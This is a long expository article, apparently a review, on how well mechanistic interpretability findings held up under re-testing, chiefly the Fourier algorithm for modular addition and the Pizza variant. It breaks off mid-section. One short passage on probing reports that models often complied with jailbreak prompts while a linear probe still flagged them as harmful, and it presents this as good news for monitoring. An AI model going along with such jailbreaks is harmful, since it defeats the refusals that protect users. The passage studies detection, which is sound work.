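# Which Independently Produced Interpretability Findings Survived Later Scrutiny

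## The findings, who produced them, and how they were re-tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts perform. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but a training algorithm sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers try to recover that procedure. Between 2022 and 2024, students, academics and people without an institutional post published some of the field's best-known results. They described a network that adds numbers using trigonometry, another whose internal state encodes an Othello board, vocabulary items that make a language model malfunction, and the sparse autoencoder, a technique for splitting a network's internal state into readable pieces. The AI company Anthropic had already described the induction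 head, a small mechanism that continues repeated text, and outsiders later tested that result as well.

How well such results last is in dispute. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, wrote that new findings had regularly caused brief excitement, "but so far, none have stood the test of time". They gave five cases:

- Feature visualisation, a way of picturing what excites a single neuron, often gave strange images, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things.
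- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT showed a clear pattern on one set of texts and a different one on another.
- A months-long study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components for one task, but their performance dropped when the task's format changed slightly.
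- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

That is weak support for the word "none". Four of the five cases concern techniques for looking inside models, and only the Chinchilla study proposed an explanation of how a particular network does a particular task. Sparse autoencoders are the only case on the list that came from the independent work of 2022 to 2024. Hendrycks and Hiscott did not discuss modular addition, Othello, induction heads or glitch tokens.

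At least one of those has a defender outside the laboratories. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, called induction heads especially promising candidates for a component that recurs across models. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, where they develop along similar lines during training, work with the same kind of partner head and tend to sit at a similar relative depth. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a position in between. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, two months after the attack, he said that using a model's internals to understand it had "actually gone pretty great", while the hope of understanding a model fully "hasn't really panned out". Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Hendrycks works on representation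 engineering, the rival approach his essay recommends, and Nanda led the modular addition work.

Part of the dispute is about whether interpretability is useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott called its returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted to scale the field down. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, found this kind of complaint unfair and replied that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the dominant architecture. Nanda was more guarded in an earlier interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that induction heads might have inspired one such design but that he did not know whether it was any good. A finding can be true without being useful, however, and judging whether it survived scrutiny requires knowing roughly what the networks consist of and how researchers test claims about them.

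### Inside a transformer

All the findings concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or fragments of words ("nappies" takes two), but a token can equally stand for a number or a move in a game. The network begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, its embedding. From there every position in the sequence has its own running total, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that total and adds something to it. At the end the total for one position is

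x = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

where e is the embedding, each h is the output of an attention head and each m the output of an MLP layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. One set of a head's parameters determines how much weight each position gets, with the weights adding up to one, and another set determines what the head copies from there. In a language model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the stream by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and map the result back. Those intermediate numbers are the neurons, and a layer has perhaps 4,000 of them. Researchers once hoped that every neuron would represent one feature, meaning one property of the input. Nanda told AXRP that models instead seem to represent more features than they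 have neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, which causes some interference. The field calls this superposition, and sparse autoencoders were meant to solve the problem it creates.

A final matrix turns x into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities. Because x is a sum, a researcher who sets aside a rescaling step can calculate how much each head by itself added to any token's score.

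### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Nanda's team at DeepMind used a linear probe, which classifies using a weighted sum of the activations, to test whether a model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They collected activations from both kinds of prompt, fitted weights that separated the two groups, and then tried the same weights on new prompts. The probe worked well even on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, of a kind absent from its training data. The models often complied with these prompts even though the probe could still detect that they were harmful. This result was good news for monitoring, but it also shows a weakness of probing as evidence, because a probe can detect information that isn't governing the model's answer.

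Ablation tests causes more directly. The researcher removes a part's output, or replaces it with its average, and observes what the network can no longer do. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One head in the ninth layer strongly raised the score of the right name. But Nanda recounted on AXRP that when the researchers deleted this head, the model did about as well as before, because a head in the next layer took over its function. An ablation with no visible effect therefore does not prove that the part was unused.

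Activation patching swaps activations between two runs. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The researcher repeats the Colosseum run, but overwrites one activation, k, with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If F is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the swap is

Δ(k) = F(Colosseum run with k swapped in) − F(Colosseum run as it was).

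Most swaps have almost no effect, but a few change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. In early layers, the swaps that matter are at the last token of "Colosseum"; over a later band of layers, the effect moves to the final token of the sentence, where the model gives its answer. Nanda regards this as extremely good evidence that the copied activation holds the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, caution that the choice of prompts can change the outcome, that scoring in probabilities rather than logits can change how components rank by importance, and that a transplanted activation can push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

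### What "independent" means

"Independent" here means outside the interpretability teams of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, and includes university groups, small organisations and people working on their own. The modular addition paper has five authors, three who listed themselves as independent researchers and two from the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda, its lead author, had left Anthropic before he did the work. Only one of the five findings, induction heads, came from a frontier laboratory, Anthropic, and outside researchers contributed by re-testing it.

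| Finding | First made public | Where its authors worked at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | December 2021, extended in 2022 | Anthropic |
| Fourier algorithm for modular addition | August 2022 (post), January 2023 (paper) | Three independent, two at Berkeley |
| Board positions in an Othello model | October 2022 | Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University |
| Sparse autoencoder features | December 2022 (interim report), September 2023 (paper) | Conjecture, a London start-up, for the report; MATS, EleutherAI and Apollo Research for the paper |
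| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | MATS |

MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. EleutherAI is a non-profit group that does its research in the open, and Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation. Company laboratories were doing similar work, and Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder paper at almost the same time as the MATS team.

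The labels give people's affiliations when they published, and many soon moved. Nanda was about to join DeepMind when he spoke to AXRP. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the MATS paper on sparse autoencoders, was at Anthropic by the summer of 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT, as well as Jessica Rumbelow, one of the two discoverers of glitch tokens, who was by then at Leap Laboratories. The field is small, and the same people often appear in different roles. Nanda had a minor part in Anthropic's induction heads paper, led the work on modular addition, and later re-examined the Othello model with one of its original authors. Confirmation from within such a circle is worth something, though less than confirmation from people with no stake in the result.

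### Four claims in one finding

A finding usually combines an observation, a proposed mechanism, a claim about how widely it applies, and a claim about what it shows about networks in general. Induction heads are an example. Researchers observed that when a token has already appeared in the text, some attention heads attend to the token that followed it earlier and raise that following token's score. The proposed mechanism is that a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head matches the current token against those marks. Nanda told AXRP that the Anthropic team found such heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The broader claim was that these heads account for a large part of in-context learning, which is a language model's improvement on a task from material in its prompt.

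Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next. Trott is confident about the scope of induction heads, but he notes in the same passage that researchers still dispute how directly they contribute to in-context learning. The same distinction applies to two cases on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list. As Nanda described it on AXRP, the BERT neuron did respond to dates and facts in Wikipedia text, but in other kinds of text it responded to song lyrics and various unrelated things. The Chinchilla components did take part in the original task. In both cases the observation held, but the assumption that it would extend to other inputs was wrong.

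A finding's scope therefore includes both the range of models and the range of inputs it holds for. Critics have also questioned the range of inputs for induction heads, arguing that the same heads do other things on other text. Olah, who founded Anthropic's interpretability work, replied in an online discussion that "most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads", which concedes that they may also do other things.

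### Three kinds of re-test

The least demanding check is to run the original code again, which catches bugs, missing files and misreported numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, most often because the code would not run properly. In one piece, the reported correlation was 0.66 but the re-run gave 0.72, because a calculation had used only some of the examples. Since most of the pieces were produced by AI agents, this failure rate is weak evidence about the published literature. Even a perfect re-run would show only that the reported results match what the code does.

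Repeating a test on other models checks how widely a finding holds. The mildest version changes only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Trott did this for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, the kind that induction heads depend on. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran ten English stories through them at 16 points in their training. For every head he computed the average share of attention that went from each token to the one before it. In nearly every case, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. Larger models developed this attention earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' location in the network varied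 much more, so it generalises only loosely. Trott adds that he measured where the heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function.

Testing a claim with a new method is a harder test, because a method can itself produce the pattern it is used to detect. A flaw in one method is unlikely to explain a result that both a probe and a patching experiment support. If the two disagree, the conclusion may have depended on the method. Lan and colleagues point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how networks learn certain group operations, and to a third that found both partly right. They also cite work arguing that several different circuits (sets of parts and connections said to carry out a task) can match the same behaviour equally well. The most important tests of a claim about mechanism are therefore those that a rival mechanism would have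 failed.

### Held, refined, overturned, unresolved

We can judge whether a finding survived scrutiny only if it could have turned out to be false. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this requirement in their definition of the field, arguing that its explanations must be causal and falsifiable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites several recent calls for the same standard, which suggests that researchers do not yet routinely meet it.

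A claim has held if it passes later tests as originally stated. It is refined if other researchers reproduce the observation but have to restate the mechanism behind it or narrow the range of cases the claim covers. It is overturned only if later tests contradict it.

A claim is unresolved if its original evidence no longer suffices but nobody has shown it to be false. Suppose a team concludes from a probe alone that a network uses some piece of information, and critics then point out that probes also detect information a network ignores. The team's conclusion may still be right, but the probe isn't enough to support it. The claim stays unresolved until someone runs an ablation or patching experiment, which could settle it. Each of the four claims in a finding gets its own verdict, so an observation can hold even if the mechanism proposed for it is overturned.

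## The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again at a fixed number called the modulus, P. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, written 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12. For a given modulus there are only P² possible sums, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. A network can memorise the training sums, but it needs a method to get the others right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out such a method from the weights of small transformers. They concluded that the networks turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

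### How the algorithm works

Imagine the numbers from 0 to P − 1 spaced evenly round a circle. Let w = 2πk/P, where k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round. For two inputs a and b, the network's embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are the coordinates of two points on the circle. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these coordinates together, following the angle-sum identities of school trigonometry:

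cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the point at the angle for a + b. Wrapping round needs no extra step, since 14 hours and 2 hours are the same place on the clock. The last matrices score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so a matrix can compute this step as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results.

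In 8 + 6 mod 12, for example, each hour is 30 degrees at frequency 1, so 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. That point lies at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so the margin is small. At frequency 5 each hour is 150 degrees, and neighbouring numbers land far apart.

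| Candidate answer c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With either frequency alone, a wrong answer scores only 0.13 less than the right one. When the two frequencies' scores are added, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1. The same thing happens on the larger clock that Nanda and colleagues used, where P was 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel.

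### The evidence from one network

The main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The team trained it for 40,000 passes over 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks weights that don't help fit the training data. Each input had three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. By the end of training, it got nearly all the unseen sums right.

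The first sign of the algorithm was periodicity. A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves, and for P = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. Only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made real use of five, which the team called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The periodicity was striking because nobody had built waves into the network. It doesn't establish that the network runs this algorithm, because a network might use the same waves in some other way. The Pizza algorithm, described in the next section, for example, starts from the same circular embedding.

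More direct evidence came from the weights between the MLP neurons and the logits. Nanda and colleagues multiplied these weight matrices together and found that the product consisted almost entirely of ten waves in c, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The remainder had less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Each wave corresponds to one direction in the space of MLP activations, and if the network uses the algorithm, activations along that direction should follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, which is a good fit for five adjustable numbers, given that the network produces about 1.4 million logits over all the pairs.

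The team then found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. This is the weakest part of the case, because it leaves out 79 neurons and because a formula that fits a neuron's output doesn't show how the neuron produces it. Later work corrected this description of the neurons.

The team used ablations to test whether the network relied on the waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, and removing all five left the network no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies, which were 95 per cent of the total by the paper's count, slightly improved performance. The loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability, fell by 70 per cent, though it was already only 0.00000024. In a similar test on the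 MLP activations, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while deleting only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Unlike in GPT-2 Small, no backup took over when the team removed the parts the algorithm describes, and those parts were enough by themselves.

The same team repeated the analysis on four more random seeds and found three or four key frequencies in each, though the frequencies differed every time. They also varied the share of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. They concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used "some variation" of the algorithm. The variation could be large. In one run with 80 per cent of the pairs as training data, the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits. The team also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random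 neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With the mildest dropout, the formula explained between 71 and 74 per cent of the variance, and the embeddings no longer concentrated on a few frequencies.

### Grokking and its three phases

The paper's title refers to grokking, the name Power and colleagues gave in 2022 to a delayed jump in accuracy. A network often gets every training sum right early on while still failing on nearly all the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply only much later. In Nanda's main run, the jump came after about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs). From the outside, the network seems to learn the rule suddenly.

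Knowing the algorithm, the team could check what was going on before the jump. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it shows how well the Fourier algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are taken out. A network that has merely memorised those sums should hardly suffer from this, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, but a network that relies on the algorithm should suffer badly. The two measures divided the main run into three phases:

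- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting the training sums without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was moving over to the Fourier algorithm, although its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed.
- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised solution disappeared, the weights shrank sharply, and test loss dropped.

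On this account, the network builds the algorithm before the jump, but leftover memorised answers interfere with it until then. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, drives the change. Memorisation and the Fourier algorithm both fit the training sums, but weight decay favours the Fourier algorithm because it needs smaller weights. Consistent with this, networks trained without weight decay or any other restraint on training (regularisation) never grokked. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty that pushes individual weights to exactly zero did not.

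Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. With 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, without grokking. With 10 or 20 per cent, it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. In the other four seeds, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use their measures to predict when the jump in generalisation would happen.

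### The same waves in other networks

One way to test a proposed algorithm is to build it by hand. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a simpler network with no attention and a single hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. Squaring a sum yields a product of its two terms, and that product splits up again:

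2cos(wa + φ₁)cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The useful part is the one with a + b. Gromov gave each neuron an output weight of cos(wc + φ₃) for answer c and set φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The useful parts then have the same phase across neurons and add up to cos(w(a + b − c)). The unwanted parts have random phases and mostly cancel, and they cancel better with more neurons. This gives a formula for every weight, so the network can do modular addition without training.

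He then trained networks of this kind and compared their weights with the formula, using P = 97 in the examples he plotted. The trained weights were also periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered strongly around zero. This match is good evidence because the relation between the phases comes from the mathematics of the task, and training could have produced weights that didn't satisfy it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the comparison to sums of four numbers mod 11, where the trained weights were also periodic and resembled the formula.

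Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, moved further from the original setting by training a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model saw pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. When each letter always had the same picture, the attention layer represented the two inputs as waves at four main frequencies. One step later, products such as cos(wa)sin(wb) had largely replaced the separate waves, with the signs and pairings that the trigonometric identities require. Kim and colleagues had to estimate the output directions from the model's activations, because a model that draws pictures has no logits to trace back from. This makes their result a little less direct than the original,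 but it shows the same steps in a very different model.

Networks can also learn near-square waves, which flip between a high and a low value. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found them in the input weights of one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative inputs into zero. The rest of the structure matched Gromov's description. In neurons with a clear wave, all three sets of weights shared one frequency, and the output phase almost exactly equalled the sum of the input phases. Swaroop also built networks with either square or cosine input waves. With 128 ReLU neurons, the square-wave network got 80 per cent of sums right and the cosine network 75 per cent, but with squaring neurons cosines did better. The activation function therefore seems to determine the shape of the wave. The identities in Nanda's paper describe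 the dominant frequency of a square-wave neuron, but the wave also contains other frequencies.

### Why training arrives at Fourier features

Reverse-engineering a network doesn't explain why training produces the algorithm it finds. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offered a proof for the kind of network that Gromov had used. A network's margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer, on the sum where this gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights would widen the gap, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. By an earlier theorem, the best solutions to the training problem approach the largest possible margin as regularisation becomes very weak.

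Morwani and colleagues proved that in every maximum-margin network with at least 4(P − 1) hidden neurons, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem in full, including Gromov's relation between the phases. Weights that are not concentrated on particular frequencies can also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin. In experiments, networks with squaring neurons approached the predicted maximum margin.

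The proof covers only networks with squaring neurons, no attention and a particular way of measuring the size of the weights. It also assumes that the network trains on all the sums, so there are no unseen sums and no grokking to explain. The theorem requires all the frequencies (56 when P is 113), while Nanda's main network, the original transformer, used five. Margin maximisation therefore explains single-frequency neurons in the simpler network, but not why the transformer used so few frequencies.

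The theorem also concerns the end point of training, and later theory has tried to describe how networks get there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied two-layer networks, with ReLU activations in its experiments and quadratic activations in its theory. In its account, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment grows at the expense of the rest.

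*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to finite groups, a large family of operations that includes modular addition. It proved that, from a random start, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation with probability one. Irreducible representations are the basic building blocks of a group's structure, and for modular addition they are the Fourier waves. The winning frequency outgrows the others exponentially fast. The proof again needs neurons that square their input and the complete table of sums, and it assumes an idealised form of training in which the weights change continuously.

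Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, objected that such work begins by writing the weights as Fourier waves, which assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. They began with the training data instead. Adding a fixed a to every possible b shifts all the answers by the same amount. The statistics that drive early training have this same shift structure, and Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their form under every shift. Each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others early in training. This derivation assumes small initial weights, but it comes closest to explaining why the task itself should lead to sines and cosines.

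Networks may also learn these waves one at a time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports a small experiment with P = 20 and inputs built from three cosine waves of different strengths. Training moved through a series of plateaus, each corresponding to the appearance of one Fourier feature.

### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) considers the smallest possible case, a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table of sums without weight decay. It gives a counterexample to the idea that such a neuron must always end up with one frequency.

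Training does not always concentrate a neuron's Fourier energy in a single frequency. Memana initialises a neuron so that it responds only to the pair 0 + 0 and its output weights favour every answer except the correct one. Any response from the neuron then increases the loss, so training reduces the response to zero. At that point a ReLU neuron passes no signal and receives no gradient, so its weights stay fixed. Their Fourier energy is spread evenly over all the frequencies, with a share of 2/(P − 1) each, which is under 2 per cent for P = 113. Nearby starting points lead to the same result, so the failure has a nonzero probability when the initial weights are random.

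An appendix gives stronger versions. In one, the neuron stays active forever but memorises a single entry of the table. Another shows the same failure in ordinary step-by-step gradient descent. Memana developed and first drafted the appendix with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, then edited it.

This refutes the general claim that training always drives a ReLU neuron to a single frequency. It doesn't contradict He and colleagues, whose neurons square their input and have no region where their output stays at zero, or Morwani and colleagues, whose result requires at least 4(P − 1) neurons. Memana points out that one neuron could never learn the whole table, and that the question remains open for activation functions that are positive everywhere. The constructions also don't cover Adam, the family of training methods that includes Nanda's. The main proof starts from a very unusual state, in which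 the neuron responds to exactly one pair. With ordinary random weights, a neuron would initially respond to about half of the pairs, so the chance of starting in that state is tiny for a modulus like 113. The result doesn't affect Nanda's claim about whole networks, and his own main network had neurons that didn't fit a single frequency.

### What later work did to the account of grokking

The explanation of grokking has held up less well than the algorithm, particularly the part about weight decay. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent without regularisation, though adding it made them grok sooner and with less data. In Nanda's run the weights shrank sharply as test performance improved, whereas Gromov's began to grow at the onset of grokking. The two used different architectures, training methods and loss functions, so each may be right about his own networks, but a cleanup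 driven by weight decay can't explain grokking in general.

Wang and colleagues give weight decay a narrower role, as a threshold that a neuron's main frequency must outgrow to survive. They trained two-layer networks on data with a tenth of the labels wrong. With no weight decay, the networks memorised all the training data and got none of the unseen sums right. A small amount let them generalise while still memorising the wrong labels, a larger amount kept them from memorising those labels, and an even larger amount stopped them from learning at all.

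Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, reject the explanation more broadly. They argue that weight decay by itself only makes the embeddings more uniform, and that the position of the training sums in the table limits how accurate a network can become. They could control that limit by choosing the sums. They propose a simpler measure than Nanda's, the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers, and they think Fourier measures work because they indirectly capture the same uniformity. It is hard to see how that could replace the Fourier account, because at Nanda's key frequency of 52, successive numbers are 166 degrees apart on the circle, so the distance between neighbours reveals little about how the network adds. Their point about which sums the network trains on does add something, since Nanda's team varied only the number of sums.

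Swaroop's results challenge the account of the first phase. He trained networks on data with up to 30 per cent wrong labels, and at the highest level they got 0.4 per cent of unseen sums right. He then measured each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8 per cent. The procedure also recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had only just memorised their training data and had not yet grokked. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present during memorisation.

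This evidence has the same weakness as a probe. It shows that the weights contain the right frequencies and phases, but Swaroop supplied the clean waves, and the networks were still getting the sums wrong. Nanda's excluded loss measured what the network relied on, which in the first phase did not yet include the key frequencies. So both results can be true, and most importantly, they agree that useful structure builds up well before test accuracy jumps.

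### Addition in language models

All of these networks were built for one small task. Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models have more circuits and that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work. Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition, because a language model has to get the size of the answer right as well as its remainder.

Researchers have, however, observed Fourier features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* notes. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that low-frequency features approximate the size of the answer, while high-frequency features determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Models that they trained on addition from scratch used only the low-frequency features and were less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark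 (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a claim closer to Nanda's. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. Based on interventions on the activations, they argued that the models add by rotating this helix.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when a number or result falls in a certain range and promoting the answers that fit. Together these rules form a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. The two descriptions may overlap, since a neuron that responds to even results fits either one. But periodic features do not show that a language model runs the whole algorithm that Nanda found, just as periodic embeddings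 did not show this for the small transformer.

Nanda and colleagues' finding that their small transformers use a Fourier algorithm for modular addition has held up. Later work has refined their account of grokking. It is still unresolved whether language models add in the same way.

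## The Pizza algorithm and whether it differs from the Clock

The Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found adds two angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and two colleagues, all at MIT, named it the Clock and reported that networks of almost the same design use a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages two points on the circle. They warned that if a small change of design produces a different algorithm for the same task, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next. Later work has largely confirmed their description of the Pizza but has cast doubt on whether the Clock is a separate algorithm.

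### Averaging two points on a circle

The Pizza starts from the Clock's embedding, with a at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)), and takes the midpoint of the two. By the standard identities for adding two sines or two cosines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b. The factor in front, which depends only on a − b, sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the area closest to it forms two opposite slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

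For 8 + 6 mod 12 at frequency 1, the two points lie at 240 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint is at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The sum 0 + 2 has the same answer, 2, and its midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the other half of the same line through the centre.

The answer 2 itself sits at 60 degrees, so the network still has to double the angle. Doubling 30 gives 60, and doubling 210 gives 420, which is the same place. The Clock has to multiply its two inputs together, but the Pizza can make do with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since one can pass on the positive part of a number and the other the negative part. With t = w(a + b)/2, this gives

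½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)| − ½|sin(wa) + sin(wb)| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

and a version with shifted angles gives the matching sine. Two absolute values are a crude approximation. For 8 + 6 the left side is 0.32 and the right side 0.43. Trained networks do better by using more neurons, and in one that Zhong and colleagues took apart weight by weight, 44 neurons served a single circle.

The output weights then score each candidate answer c. The result is the Clock's score, cos(w(a + b − c)), with an extra factor in front:

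Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor comes from averaging. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike must contain cos(w(a − b)/2), so they identified a Pizza by the factor in its outputs rather than by the exact circuit that produced it.

### Opposite numbers and the circles that repair them

For 8 + 6 the factor is 0.87, which shrinks all the scores equally, so 2 still scores highest. For 1 + 7 the factor is zero, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock and their midpoint is the centre. Every candidate answer therefore scores 0. The midpoints for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre, although the three sums have different answers (8, 10 and 0). The Clock avoids this problem by adding the angles. For 1 + 7, it adds 30 and 210 degrees to get 240, the position of 8.

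Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, and with an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite. Some come close, however, and for these the factor falls to 0.03. Which pairs suffer depends on the frequency, so a network can cover for one circle with others. The constant-attention network that they studied most closely had three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Their formula gives these factors for the pairs that each circle handles worst:

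| Difference between a and b | Factor at frequency 17 | Factor at frequency 3 | Factor at frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

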